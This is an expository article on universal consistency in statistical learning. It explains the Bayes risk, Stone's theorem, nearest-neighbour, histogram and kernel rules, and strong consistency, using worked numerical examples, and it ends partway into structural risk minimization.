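# Universal consistency: learning with no restriction on the function class

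## What does it mean for a learning rule to be universally consistent?

In statistics and machine learning, a learning rule is a procedure that turns a data set of any size into predictions about new cases. A rule is universally consistent if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever probability distribution produced the data. Its user does not have to assume beforehand that the true relationship is linear, smooth or simple. Before 1977 nobody knew whether such a rule existed. Several familiar methods are universally consistent, including the nearest-neighbour vote, which gives a new case the majority label among the most similar past cases. The idea also applies to learners that choose actions and collect rewards.

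### The best possible error

The simplest setting is binary classification. An observer sees an input x, a list of d numbers such as blood test results, and predicts a label of 0 or 1, standing for, say, healthy or ill. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, treat the input and label as a random pair (X, Y) with a fixed but unknown distribution. The data are n independent draws from that distribution.

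Two objects describe the distribution completely. One is the distribution of the inputs alone. The other is the regression function η, which gives the expected label for each input:

η(x) = E[Y | X = x] = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

The input need not determine the label, so η can take values strictly between 0 and 1. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give two reasons. People make mistakes when they label data, for instance when they sort email into spam and non-spam. Classes can also overlap. For example, a person 1.80 metres tall could be male or female.

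A classifier g is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and its error is L(g) = P(g(X) ≠ Y). Someone who knew η could write down the best classifier at once. Predicting 1 at the point x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). So the best policy is to predict 1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. This is the Bayes classifier, g*. It picks the smaller risk at every single point, so no other function can have a lower error overall. Its error is the Bayes risk:

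L* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

Suppose an input has only two possible values, a and b, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and let η(a) = 0.9 and η(b) = 0.3. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 at a and 0 at b, and its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. Of the three other possible classifiers, always predicting 1 has error 0.34, always predicting 0 has error 0.66, and the reverse of the Bayes classifier has error 0.82. No classifier, however much data it is trained on, can have error below 0.18, because the label is random even when the input is known.

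The Bayes risk is the lowest error probability achievable from the given inputs, so it depends on what the observer sees. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with a student who passes a course exactly when T + B + E is below 7, where T is hours of television, B is beers per day, and E represents intangible factors such as laziness. The three are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. An observer who sees all three can predict perfectly, so the Bayes risk L* is 0. It rises to about 0.0200 when the observer sees only T and B, about 0.0224 with only T, and about 0.0296 with none of them.

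### Weak, strong and universal consistency

A learning rule is a sequence of recipes g_1, g_2, g_3 and so on, one for each sample size. The recipe g_n takes n labelled examples and returns a classifier. The error L_n of that classifier is itself random, because a different sample would have produced a different classifier. This leaves room for two notions of convergence, which Devroye and colleagues define as follows:

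- A rule is (weakly) consistent for a distribution if the expected error E[L_n] converges to L* as n grows.
- A rule is strongly consistent for a distribution if L_n itself converges to L* with probability one.

Since L_n always lies between L* and 1, weak consistency is equivalent to the probability that L_n exceeds L* by more than ε going to zero for every ε > 0. Strong consistency implies weak consistency, but the converse can fail. Suppose that X is uniform on [0, 1], that L* is below 1/2, and that we change a strongly consistent rule so that it reverses all its predictions whenever the latest input falls below 1/n. The reversal has probability 1/n, so the expected error still converges to L*. But the draws are independent and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one, reversals occur infinitely often as a single data set grows. Such rules are artificial, and the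 two notions coincide for most well-behaved rules.

A rule is weakly (or strongly) universally consistent if it is weakly (or strongly) consistent for every distribution of (X, Y). Consistency for only some distributions is much easier to achieve. According to *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026), a procedure based on a parametric model (a formula with a fixed number of unknown constants) will most often converge to a risk above the minimum.

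Fix and Hodges proposed the nearest-neighbour vote in 1951. The term "Bayes risk consistency" seems to date from a 1966 paper by Van Ryzin. In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that the limiting error of the single-nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the Bayes risk. The limit is E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))], the probability that two independent labels at the same point disagree. In the two-point example the limit is 0.276 and the Bayes risk is 0.18, so the rule is not consistent there.

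Every consistency result before 1977 came with restrictions on the distribution. Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) gave general conditions under which weighted averages of past labels are consistent. The k-nearest-neighbour rule meets them for every distribution if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero. Devroye and colleagues recall that the result "stunned the nonparametric community", though few researchers at the time were concerned with universal consistency. Their 1996 book made universal consistency its organising theme.

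### What it means to have no function class

Most of learning theory starts from a function class, a set of functions to which the learner or the analyst restricts attention in advance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of an underwater camera that has to pick out sea bass. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, so each picture is a point in a square. One possible class contains all straight lines that divide the square, with "sea bass" on one side. Another contains the quadratic curves, and a larger one contains all polynomial curves.

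For a rule that picks its classifier from a class C, the distance from the Bayes risk splits into two parts:

L(g_n) − L* = [L(g_n) − inf L(g) over g in C] + [inf L(g) over g in C − L*].

The first bracket is the extra error from not knowing which member of C is best, and it can shrink with more data. The second is the extra error from restricting the choice to C, and it stays the same however much data we have. For example, if the sea bass occupy a round patch in the middle of the square, even the best straight line has a higher error than g*. In the two-point example, if C contains only the two constant classifiers, its best error is 0.34, which is 0.16 above the error of g*.

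Universal consistency requires the rule to match the best of all measurable functions, not only the best in a restricted class. Measurable functions are those regular enough for their error to have a definite value, which in practice includes anything one could write as a formula or a program. The learner cannot compute the best of these functions because it does not know η, although Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that allowing every function is the most natural choice at first glance.

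*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) also describes a function class as a way to state assumptions about the distribution. The simplest such assumption is realizability, which means that the class contains functions with error arbitrarily close to zero. Having no function class therefore means making no assumption of this kind about the distribution and placing no restriction on the functions the rule is compared with.

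A universally consistent rule may be able to output only some functions at a given sample size. The histogram rule, for example, cuts the input space into equal cubes and takes a majority vote inside each, so it can return only functions that are constant on each cube. The cubes shrink as the sample size grows, and this limitation disappears in the limit.

Universal consistency still assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the inputs are finite lists of numbers. Independence can fail badly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the few compounds they test, so the labelled compounds are not a representative sample.

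### The order of quantifiers

Everything about universal consistency depends on the order in which "for every distribution" and "there is a sample size" appear. Compare two promises:

1. For every distribution and every tolerance ε, there is a sample size beyond which the expected error is within ε of L*.
2. For every tolerance ε, there is a sample size beyond which the expected error is within ε of L* for every distribution.

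Universal consistency lets the sample size needed for a given accuracy depend on the distribution. This makes it much weaker than a uniform guarantee, which requires a single sample size to work for all distributions.

A rule can converge on every distribution in a family even though no single sample size is enough for all of them. Suppose a rule memorises the labels it has seen and predicts 0 everywhere else, and the input takes K equally likely values, all with label 1. The rule errs exactly when the new input is one it has never seen, which has probability (1 − 1/K)^n. For any fixed K this goes to zero as n grows, but larger K requires larger n. At n = 1,000, the error is negligible for K = 10, about 0.37 for K = 1,000, and 0.999 for K = 1,000,000. A cleverer rule would do better on this family, but Devroye and colleagues prove that for every rule and every n, there is a distribution with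 L* = 0 on which the rule does hardly better than a coin flip. This does not contradict universal consistency, because the bad distribution changes with n.

*Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (Bousquet, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes learning guarantees by what the required sample size may depend on, besides the desired accuracy and confidence. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard model with a uniform guarantee.

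| Guarantee | Sample size may also depend on | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learning of a class | the class | best function in the class |
| Universal learning of a class | the class and the distribution | best function in the class |
| Universal consistency | the distribution | best measurable function |

The same paper contains a case where the order determines whether learning is possible at all. Differential privacy requires that the probability distribution of a procedure's output barely change when one person's record changes. Under this requirement, PAC learning is impossible even for one-dimensional thresholds, which predict 1 above some cut-off and 0 below. Yet Bousquet, Kaplan and colleagues construct a single private rule that is universally consistent for inputs in the unit cube, by adding a little random noise to the histogram rule's vote in each small cube. This rule learns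 thresholds too, though at a speed that depends on the distribution.

Researchers disagree about which order matters. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues argue that the uniform version is too pessimistic because it lets the worst-case distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source of the data stays the same as the learner collects more. But someone with 1,000 examples may not know whether K is ten or a million. This person can learn nothing about the present sample from the first promise, but can from a uniform guarantee. For a suitable class, as Sterkenburg explains, a uniform guarantee ensures with high probability that every function's training error is close to its true error, so a poor choice of class will probably show up. Both arguments seem correct insofar as they address different questions, one about a procedure in the long run and the other about a data set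 in hand.

### Learning which numbers are rational

Some distributions look impossible to learn, such as this one from Devroye and colleagues. A fair coin flip determines how X is drawn. On heads, X is uniform on [0, 1], so it is irrational with probability one. On tails, X comes from a list r_1, r_2, r_3, … of all the rational numbers in [0, 1], where r_1 has probability 1/2, r_2 has 1/4, r_3 has 1/8 and so on. The label is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational.

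The label is a function of the input, so L* = 0. But every interval contains infinitely many rational and irrational numbers, so η jumps between 0 and 1 everywhere, and finitely many digits are not enough to tell whether a number is rational. Even so, the error of the rule that copies the label of the nearest example goes to zero.

Suppose first that the new X is rational. The probabilities on the list add up to one, so a few rationals have nearly all of the probability, and the first ten have all but 1/1,024 of it. A large sample almost certainly contains all ten. If the new X is one of them, its nearest example is the same number and has label 1.

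Now suppose that the new X is irrational. The rule errs only if the nearest example is rational. About half of the n examples are rational, but they are mostly repeats of the same few numbers, and the number of distinct rationals in the sample grows only like the logarithm of n. The n/2 or so irrational examples are spread over the whole interval, so the region in which a given rational is the nearest example has a length of roughly 2/n. The total length of these regions therefore goes to zero as n grows.

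A rough calculation along these lines puts the error at about 7 percent for n = 100 and below 0.1 percent for n = 20,000. The rule has not learned to test whether a number is rational, and it almost always misclassifies a rational number that is absent from the sample. Its error is small because such numbers hardly ever come up, and consistency weights errors by how often they occur.

The example depends on L* being zero, which makes the single-neighbour limit E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))] zero as well. With noisy labels, as in the two-point example, the rule has to average over many neighbours to be consistent.

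### From classification to estimating η

Averaging labels yields an estimate of η, and a good estimate of η is enough for good classification. Let η_n be any estimate that a rule computes from n examples, and let g_n be the plug-in classifier, which predicts 1 where η_n(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. With the data held fixed and the expectation taken over a new input X,

L(g_n) − L* ≤ 2 E|η_n(X) − η(X)|.

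The proof compares g_n with g* at each point x. Where they agree, they have the same error probability. Where they disagree, the error probability of g_n is higher by |2η(x) − 1|, which is twice the distance from η(x) to 1/2. In that case η(x) and η_n(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, or one of them equals 1/2, so the distance between them is at least the distance from η(x) to 1/2. The extra error probability is therefore at most 2|η(x) − η_n(x)|, and averaging over X gives the inequality.

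In the two-point example, suppose the true values are 0.9 at a and 0.3 at b, and the estimates are 0.7 and 0.55. The average gap is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22, so the inequality bounds the excess error by 0.44. The actual excess is 0.16, because the classifier is wrong only at b. If the estimate at b drops to 0.45, the bound is still 0.36 but the excess is zero, since both estimates are now on the correct side of 1/2. The bound can be very loose, and a classifier can reach the Bayes risk even when η_n never converges to η, so classification is easier than estimating η.

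The looseness of the bound doesn't matter for proving consistency. If the average gap between η_n and η goes to zero for every distribution, the plug-in classifier is universally consistent. The average gap is at most the square root of E[(η_n(X) − η(X))²], so it is enough to show that this expected squared error goes to zero, which is easier when η_n is a weighted average of labels. Devroye and colleagues prove Stone's theorem this way.

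## How can averaging nearby examples succeed for every distribution?

If many examples sat exactly at a point x, estimating η(x) would be easy. Their labels would be independent draws with mean η(x), and by the law of large numbers the fraction of 1s among them would approach η(x). But when the inputs are continuous measurements, there is usually no example exactly at x. A local averaging rule uses the examples near x instead:

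η_n(x) = W_1(x)Y_1 + W_2(x)Y_2 + … + W_n(x)Y_n.

The weights are nonnegative, add up to one, and depend on x and the inputs X_1, …, X_n but not on the labels. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives weight 1/k to each of the k examples closest to x and zero to the rest. The histogram rule gives equal weight to all examples in the same cube as x. A kernel rule gives each example a weight that depends on its distance from x. In each case the plug-in classifier takes a weighted vote.

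Averaging nearby examples plausibly works if η is continuous, since those examples have nearly the same η as x. It is much less plausible for a function as discontinuous as the one in the rational-number example. *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions* (Györfi, 2018) starts from the fact that, for any η, the mean label of the inputs within distance h of x approaches η(x) at almost every x as h shrinks. The remaining task is to find weights that use this fact with a finite sample.

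### Stone's three conditions

Stone proved that a local averaging rule is universally consistent if, for every distribution of the inputs, its weights satisfy three conditions:

(i) There is a constant c such that E[Σ W_i(X) f(X_i)] ≤ c E[f(X)] for every nonnegative function f with a finite mean.

(ii) For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight on examples farther than a from X goes to zero.

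(iii) The expected value of the largest single weight goes to zero.

Condition (ii) keeps the average local, so distant examples with different values of η cannot distort it. Condition (iii) spreads the weight over more and more examples. Without it, a few random labels could determine the prediction no matter how large the sample is.

Condition (i) is harder to interpret, and Devroye and colleagues call it technical. If f is 1 on a region A and 0 elsewhere, the condition limits the average weight on examples in A to c times the probability of A. An improbable region therefore cannot receive a large share of the weight.

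Without condition (i), a rule can fail. In the rational-number example, a rule could average only over nearby examples that are rational, using a neighbourhood that shrinks slowly enough to always contain many of them. No computer could run this rule, but its weights are a valid function of the inputs, and they satisfy (ii) and (iii) for this distribution. Yet at every irrational x the estimate is 1 and the correct value is 0, so the rule is wrong half the time. Condition (i) excludes it because the rationals beyond the first ten on the list have a total probability of about 0.0005 but end up with about half of all the weight as the neighbourhoods shrink.

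Stone also showed that, when the weights are nonnegative and add up to one, the conditions are necessary for a rule to be consistent for all distributions. A rule that violates them may still do well on a particular distribution.

### The proof

By the inequality from the previous section, it is enough to show that E[(η_n(X) − η(X))²] goes to zero. The trick is to insert an intermediate quantity,

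η̂_n(x) = W_1(x)η(X_1) + … + W_n(x)η(X_n).

This is what the rule would compute if each example came with its true η instead of a random 0 or 1. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b²,

E[(η_n(X) − η(X))²] ≤ 2E[(η_n(X) − η̂_n(X))²] + 2E[(η̂_n(X) − η(X))²].

The first term on the right measures noise, the error from seeing random labels. The second measures bias, the error from looking at points other than x.

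**Noise.** The difference η_n(X) − η̂_n(X) is the weighted sum of the deviations Y_i − η(X_i). Once we fix the inputs, these deviations are independent and have mean zero. The products of different deviations therefore average to zero, and only the squares remain. A 0/1 label has variance η(1 − η), which is at most 1/4, so the noise term is at most

(1/4) E[W_1(X)² + … + W_n(X)²] ≤ (1/4) E[max W_i(X)].

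The last step holds because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side tends to zero by condition (iii). This half of the proof uses nothing about η except that it lies between 0 and 1.

**Bias.** The difference η̂_n(X) − η(X) is the weighted average of η(X_i) − η(X). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so we need to bound

E[Σ W_i(X)(η(X_i) − η(X))²].

For a general η we cannot bound this directly, because η(X_i) may differ from η(X) however close the two points are. Instead, choose a tolerance ε and a continuous function η*, with values between 0 and 1 and equal to zero outside some bounded region, such that E[(η(X) − η*(X))²] < ε. Such a function always exists. Then go from η(X) to η(X_i) by way of η*, and use the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²):

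- Replacing η(X) by η*(X) costs at most ε, by the choice of η*.
- Moving from η*(X) to η*(X_i) costs little because η* is continuous. There is a distance a within which its value changes by less than √ε, so examples closer than a contribute less than ε. Examples farther away contribute at most their total weight, which goes to zero by condition (ii).
- Replacing η*(X_i) by η(X_i) costs at most cε, by condition (i) with f = (η* − η)².

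In the limit the bias term is therefore at most 3(2 + c)ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the bias goes to zero, and Stone's theorem follows.

The last replacement requires condition (i). The function η* is close to η on average over fresh draws of X, but the rule evaluates η* at the examples it has selected as neighbours. A bad selection could favour the points where η* and η differ, as happens with the rule that averages only over rational neighbours.

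### Why η need not be smooth

The proof approximates η with a continuous function, so η itself need not be continuous. This works because continuous functions are dense in L2, the space of functions with a finite mean square. For any distribution of the inputs and any η, some continuous function has a mean squared distance from η as small as we like.

Continuous functions can come as close as we like to any η with values between 0 and 1. Start with a function that is 1 on a set A and 0 elsewhere. There is always a closed set inside A and an open set containing A with very little probability between them. A continuous function can equal 1 on the closed set and 0 outside the open one, so it differs from the original function only in the region between them. Finite combinations of such continuous functions then approximate η.

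In the rational-number example, let η* be a continuous function that is zero except for spikes of height 1 at the first ten rationals on the list. The spikes can be as narrow as we like, so let their total width be 0.001. Then η* differs from η only at the remaining rationals, which have a total probability of about 0.0005, and at the irrationals under the spikes, which have a probability of at most 0.0005. The mean squared error between the continuous η* and the discontinuous η is therefore at most about 0.001.

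The approximating function η* depends on the distribution, and so does the distance a within which it is nearly constant. If the spikes are 0.0001 wide, the continuity of η* helps only once the neighbours are closer than that. The proof guarantees that they eventually will be, but it gives no sample size that works for every distribution.

### Checking the conditions for nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule meets all three conditions if k → ∞ and k/n → 0. The largest weight is 1/k, so condition (iii) holds when k → ∞.

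Condition (ii) follows from k/n → 0. Suppose the ball of radius a around a point x has probability p > 0. By the law of large numbers, about np of the n examples fall into the ball. Since k/n goes to zero, this number eventually exceeds k, so all k nearest neighbours are within distance a of x. Points with a ball of probability zero around them don't matter, because together they have probability zero.

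Condition (i) takes more work, and the result is known as Stone's lemma. It bounds the average of f over the k nearest neighbours of X:

(1/k) E[f(X_(1)) + … + f(X_(k))] ≤ γ_d E[f(X)],

where X_(i) is the i-th nearest neighbour of X and γ_d depends only on the dimension d.

The proof begins by exchanging X and X_i, which leaves every expectation unchanged because they are independent draws from the same distribution. We can therefore count the examples that have X as one of their k nearest neighbours, instead of asking which examples are neighbours of X. The lemma follows if that count is never more than kγ_d.

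A geometric argument gives the bound. The space around X can be covered with cones that have their tips at X and extend 30 degrees to each side of a central axis, so any two points in the same cone are at most 60 degrees apart as seen from X. The point farther from X is therefore closer to the other point than to X. Suppose we mark the k examples nearest to X in each cone. An unmarked example then has at least k examples in its cone that are closer to it than X is, so X cannot be among its k nearest neighbours. Only marked examples can have X among their k nearest neighbours, and each cone contains at most k of them.

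The constant γ_d is the number of cones needed to cover the space. Two are enough on a line and six in the plane, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Devroye and colleagues give an upper bound of (1 + 2/√(2 − √3))^d − 1, which is about 7.4 million for d = 10, and leave a proof of the better bound 3^d − 1 as an exercise.

The number of points that can share a nearest neighbour does grow with dimension. In d dimensions, put one point at the origin and 2d points at distance 1 along the positive and negative axes. The points on the axes are at least √2 apart, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of all of them. That is 4 points in the plane and 2,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A single unrepresentative example can therefore influence the prediction in many places. For any finite d the number stays bounded and the theorem holds, but in infinite-dimensional spaces the nearest-neighbour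 rule can fail.

### A worked example

Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1] and k = √n. Both requirements hold, since k → ∞ and k/n = 1/√n → 0. Away from the ends of the interval, the k nearest neighbours of x lie in a stretch of length about k/n centred on x, so the farthest is about k/(2n) away. The average of k independent 0/1 labels has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k).

| n | k | Distance to the farthest neighbour (about) | Noise (at most) |
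|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

Both columns shrink together, and neither depends on η. But η determines how much a distance of 0.005 matters. If η changes at a rate of at most 1 per unit distance, neighbours within 0.005 of x have an η within 0.005 of η(x), and at n = 10,000 the noise is ten times as large as the bias.

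Suppose instead that [0, 1] consists of 1,000 stripes, each 0.001 wide, and that the label alternates between 0 and 1 from one stripe to the next. The Bayes risk is zero. At n = 10,000, the 100 neighbours span about ten stripes. About half of them have each label, so the vote is not much better than a coin flip. At n = 1,000,000, the 1,000 neighbours span about the width of one stripe, and most of them come from the same stripe as x unless x is very close to a border. By a rough calculation, the error is a little over 1 percent. With thinner stripes, the same improvement would require a larger n.

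The theorem holds for k = n^0.1 and k = n/log n as well as for k = √n, though k = n^0.1 makes the estimate noisy and k = n/log n makes it blurred.

### Why a fixed number of neighbours is not enough

If k stays at 1, 3 or 5 as the data grow, the neighbours still move closer to x. Conditions (i) and (ii) still hold, so the bias argument still works. Only condition (iii) fails, because the largest weight stays at 1/k. In the limit, the rule behaves as if it tossed k independent coins at x, each showing 1 with probability η(x), and took the majority.

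This makes the limiting error easy to compute. Let p be the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), the error probability of the Bayes classifier at x. For odd k, the k-nearest-neighbour rule errs in the limit with probability

p + (1 − 2p) P(more than half of k coins show the rarer label).

The second term is the cost of a wrong majority. In the two-point example of the previous section, where η is 0.9 at a and 0.3 at b, three coins produce the wrong majority with probability 0.028 at a and 0.216 at b. The error is therefore about 0.122 at a and 0.386 at b. Weighting the points by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives the following limits:

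| Rule | Limiting error |
|---|---|
| 1 nearest neighbour | 0.276 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 0.228 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 0.210 |
| Bayes classifier | 0.180 |

Devroye and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for every distribution. The limiting error for odd k never increases with k, and it always lies between L* and 2L*, the range Cover and Hart found for a single neighbour. With a suitable way of breaking ties, 2k neighbours give the same limit as 2k − 1, so using an even number doesn't help. For a fixed k, no unequal weighting of the neighbours gives a lower limit than an equal vote.

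With a fixed k, the excess error over L* depends on the noise in the labels. It is at most 1/√(ke), where e ≈ 2.718, which is below 0.02 for k = 1,001. The excess is zero if η takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. If η takes any other values with positive probability, the excess is positive for every fixed k, however much data there is. It can still be small: if η equals 0.01 everywhere, the excess with three neighbours is only about 0.0003, and Devroye and colleagues recommend the three-neighbour rule in such cases.

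More neighbours are not always better, though. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and occupy two small balls that are far apart. The single-neighbour rule errs only if every example comes from the wrong ball, which for n = 10 has probability 1/1,024. With three neighbours, the rule also errs if exactly one example comes from the right ball, which raises the probability to 11/1,024. In this case, one neighbour gives a lower error probability than three or more at every sample size. k must grow for the rule to succeed on all distributions, but this increases the error on some of them.

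### Histogram and kernel rules

Devroye and colleagues show that the histogram rule with cubes of side h is universally consistent if h → 0 and nh^d → ∞ as n grows. These conditions correspond to k/n → 0 and k → ∞ for the k-nearest-neighbor rule. The first makes the vote local. The second keeps the cubes from shrinking so fast that they run out of examples, because a bounded region contains on the order of 1/h^d cubes, so each cube holds on the order of nh^d examples on average.

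A large average number of examples per cube does not guarantee that the new input X falls into a cube with many examples, since the distribution may be uneven and many cubes nearly empty. For a fixed number M, a cube is sparse if we expect it to contain fewer than 2M examples. Each sparse cube has probability below 2M/n, and a bounded region contains at most a constant times 1/h^d of them. The probability that X falls into one of them is therefore at most a constant times M/(nh^d), which goes to zero however uneven the distribution is.

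If h is too small, each cell contains few points and its average is mostly noise. In Györfi's simulation of 200 points on the interval from −1 to 1, for example, cells of width 0.03 contain only about three points each. If h is too large, averaging within cells blurs real differences in η.

Kernel rules replace the cubes with a neighbourhood centred on x. They weight each example in proportion to K((x − X_i)/h), where K is a fixed function called the kernel and h is its bandwidth. If K is 1 inside the unit ball and 0 outside, the rule takes a plain vote among all examples within distance h. The Epanechnikov kernel 1 − ‖u‖², cut off at zero, gives closer examples more weight, and the Gaussian kernel gives every example some weight. The requirements are again h → 0 and nh^d → ∞, and the theorem covers a wide class of kernels, including these three.

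The proof for the plain vote replaces the cones with a different covering argument. It uses the number of balls of radius 1/2 needed to cover a ball of radius 1, which also depends only on the dimension.

A kernel rule can fail if its bandwidth stays fixed as the sample grows. In the extreme case where K is constant, the rule ignores the inputs and takes a majority vote over all the labels. If the classes are equally common, its error is 1/2 even when L* = 0.

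A fixed bandwidth works for classification on some distributions. Suppose that X takes two equally likely values at distance 1, and that the label is always 1 at one and 0 at the other. With a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖u‖²/2) and h = 1, the estimate approaches about 0.62 where η is 1 and about 0.38 where η is 0. These limits differ from η, but the classifier's error still goes to zero because both are on the correct side of 1/2. The requirements on h and k are needed to succeed on every distribution, but a user with an easy distribution may succeed without meeting them.

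### Strong consistency

The conclusions so far concern weak consistency. A weakly consistent rule may not be strongly consistent if it keeps failing badly on rare occasions, as the artificial rule in the previous section does. Local averages avoid this because no single example has much influence on them.

The tool that makes this precise is McDiarmid's bounded-difference inequality. Suppose that a quantity depends on n independent draws, and that changing the i-th draw alone never changes the quantity by more than c_i. Then the probability that it exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

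exp(−2t² / (c_1² + … + c_n²)).

For the histogram rule, apply this to the average gap between η and its estimate. Changing one example affects at most two cubes, the one it leaves and the one it enters, and changes the average gap by at most 2/n. (The calculation uses a version of the estimate that divides by the expected number of examples in the cube instead of the actual number.) The sum of the squares is then 4/n. Together with weak consistency, which already ensures that the expected gap is small, this gives

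P(L_n − L* > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/32)

for every n above some n_0. With ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.09 at n = 10,000 and below 10^−13 at n = 100,000. These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma this implies that, with probability one, the excess error is above ε only finitely often.

The bound is not a uniform guarantee. Its right-hand side does not involve the distribution, but n_0 depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large.

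The cones also limit how much one example can affect the nearest-neighbour estimate. Changing one example affects the estimate only at those x that have the old or the new example among their k or so nearest neighbours. By the cone argument, each of these two regions has probability at most γ_d k/n, and the estimate changes by at most 1/k in each. The average gap therefore changes by at most 2γ_d/n. Since k cancels, this bound is the same whether k grows quickly or slowly.

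This argument fails if many examples are equally far from x. Suppose that all inputs are identical and that the rule breaks ties in favour of examples collected earlier. Then the first k examples determine every prediction, each has influence 1/k instead of about 1/n, and the exponential bound in n no longer follows. Ties can be frequent even if no input value repeats. For example, in four dimensions, let half of the inputs lie on the unit circle in the first two coordinates and the other half on the unit circle in the last two. Every point on one circle is then exactly √2 away from every point on the other.

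Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, solved the problem by attaching an independent random number to every example and to the new input. Among equally distant examples, the one whose number is closest to that of the new input counts as nearer. With this rule for ties, and labels that can be any numbers within fixed bounds, they proved that four statements are equivalent:

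- The average gap between the estimate and the regression function goes to zero in probability, for every distribution.
- It goes to zero with probability one, for every distribution.
- For every distribution and every ε, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is exponentially small in n once n is large enough.
- k → ∞ and k/n → 0.

So Stone's original conditions already give the strongest form of convergence. An earlier result by Devroye needed k to grow faster than log log n, a requirement since attributed to the method of proof. The condition k → ∞ allows very slow growth. If k grows only like log log log n, the average gap still goes to zero with probability one, although the estimate can keep fluctuating at individual points. The triple logarithm is only about 1.7 for n = 10^100, so no real dataset will be large enough to show this convergence.

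The number of neighbours, k, may also be random, as long as it is independent of the data used for the vote and satisfies the same two requirements with probability one. A user can therefore set aside part of the sample to choose k.

Unbounded labels, such as incomes or insurance claims, are harder to handle because one enormous value can distort an average at any time. For nearest neighbours, Devroye and colleagues proved strong consistency whenever the labels have a finite mean absolute value and k grows faster than log n, as k = √n does.

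For the ordinary kernel estimate, the question stayed open much longer. Before 2018 the only result for it covered the plain vote within distance h, with a bandwidth that stays constant over long stretches of n. Hansmann, Kohler and Walk (2018) closed this gap in *On the strong universal consistency of local averaging regression estimates* by proving a strong counterpart of Stone's theorem for labels with a finite mean square. Its conditions include versions of (i) and (ii) that hold with probability one. A condition on each example's influence, meaning its average weight over all x, replaces (iii). The sum of the squared influences, multiplied by log n, must go to zero. This holds if every influence is of order 1/n, since the product is then of order (log n)/n. The weights may be negative and need to add up to one only in the limit.

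The hardest step is the counterpart of condition (i), because it must control unbounded labels along a single data set. The proof replaces the i-th label by zero if it exceeds i. If the labels have a finite mean, this changes only finitely many of them, with probability one. The proof then uses a thinning argument from Etemadi's 1981 proof of the strong law of large numbers.

The resulting theorem covers kernels that are positive near the centre and zero outside some ball. The bandwidth must satisfy h → 0 and nh^d → ∞, and it must not vary by more than a constant factor between n and 2n. A bandwidth of n^(−γ) satisfies these conditions if γ is positive and below 1/d. The theorem covers the Epanechnikov kernel but not the Gaussian, which is positive everywhere. Walk had proved strong consistency for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian in 2005, but for a modified estimate whose denominator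 is 1 whenever the sum of the kernel values is smaller than 1.

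## Which other learning methods are universally consistent, and which are not?

Local averaging rules take a vote among nearby examples, while most other methods search a set of candidate functions, such as straight lines, trees or neural networks, for one that fits the data well. Searching can fail in three ways that voting cannot. The set may contain nothing close to the Bayes classifier, or the sample may be too small to tell good candidates from bad ones. Even when neither is a problem, the search may miss the good candidates.

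### Why a fixed class is not enough

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane. Lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

If a class has finite VC dimension V, then for every distribution, the classifier with the lowest training error has an expected error within a constant times √(V log n / n) of the best error in the class. The gap between that best error and L* is the approximation error. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension and every ε > 0, there is a distribution on which the approximation error exceeds 1/2 − ε, so it can be almost as large as possible.

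A counting argument shows why. Suppose 1,000 points in the plane are equally likely, and coin flips decide their labels. Sauer's lemma implies that a class of VC dimension 3 can label the points in at most 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 ways, about 167 million. The probability that a given classifier matches 600 or more of the flips is at most e^−20, or about 2 × 10^−9. Summing over all 167 million labellings, the probability that any classifier in the class does so is at most about 0.35. So there is at least one labelling on which every classifier in the class errs on more than 40 percent of the points, although L* is zero. With more points, this minimum error rises towards 50 percent.

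### Letting the class grow with the data

The remedy is to enlarge the class as the amount of data grows. Suppose that C_1, C_2, C_3, … are classes of finite VC dimension whose best error converges to L* for every distribution. Classifiers built from polynomials of increasing degree are one example. Devroye and colleagues show that minimising the training error over C_k is strongly universally consistent if k grows with n slowly enough that V_k log n / n goes to zero, where V_k is the VC dimension of C_k.

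A schedule fixed in advance cannot suit every distribution, because a simple pattern needs only a small class and a complicated one needs a large class early. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a way to let the data choose, called structural risk minimization. From each class C_j, take the classifier with the lowest training error. Then choose among these by minimising

training error + √(32 V_j log(en) / n).

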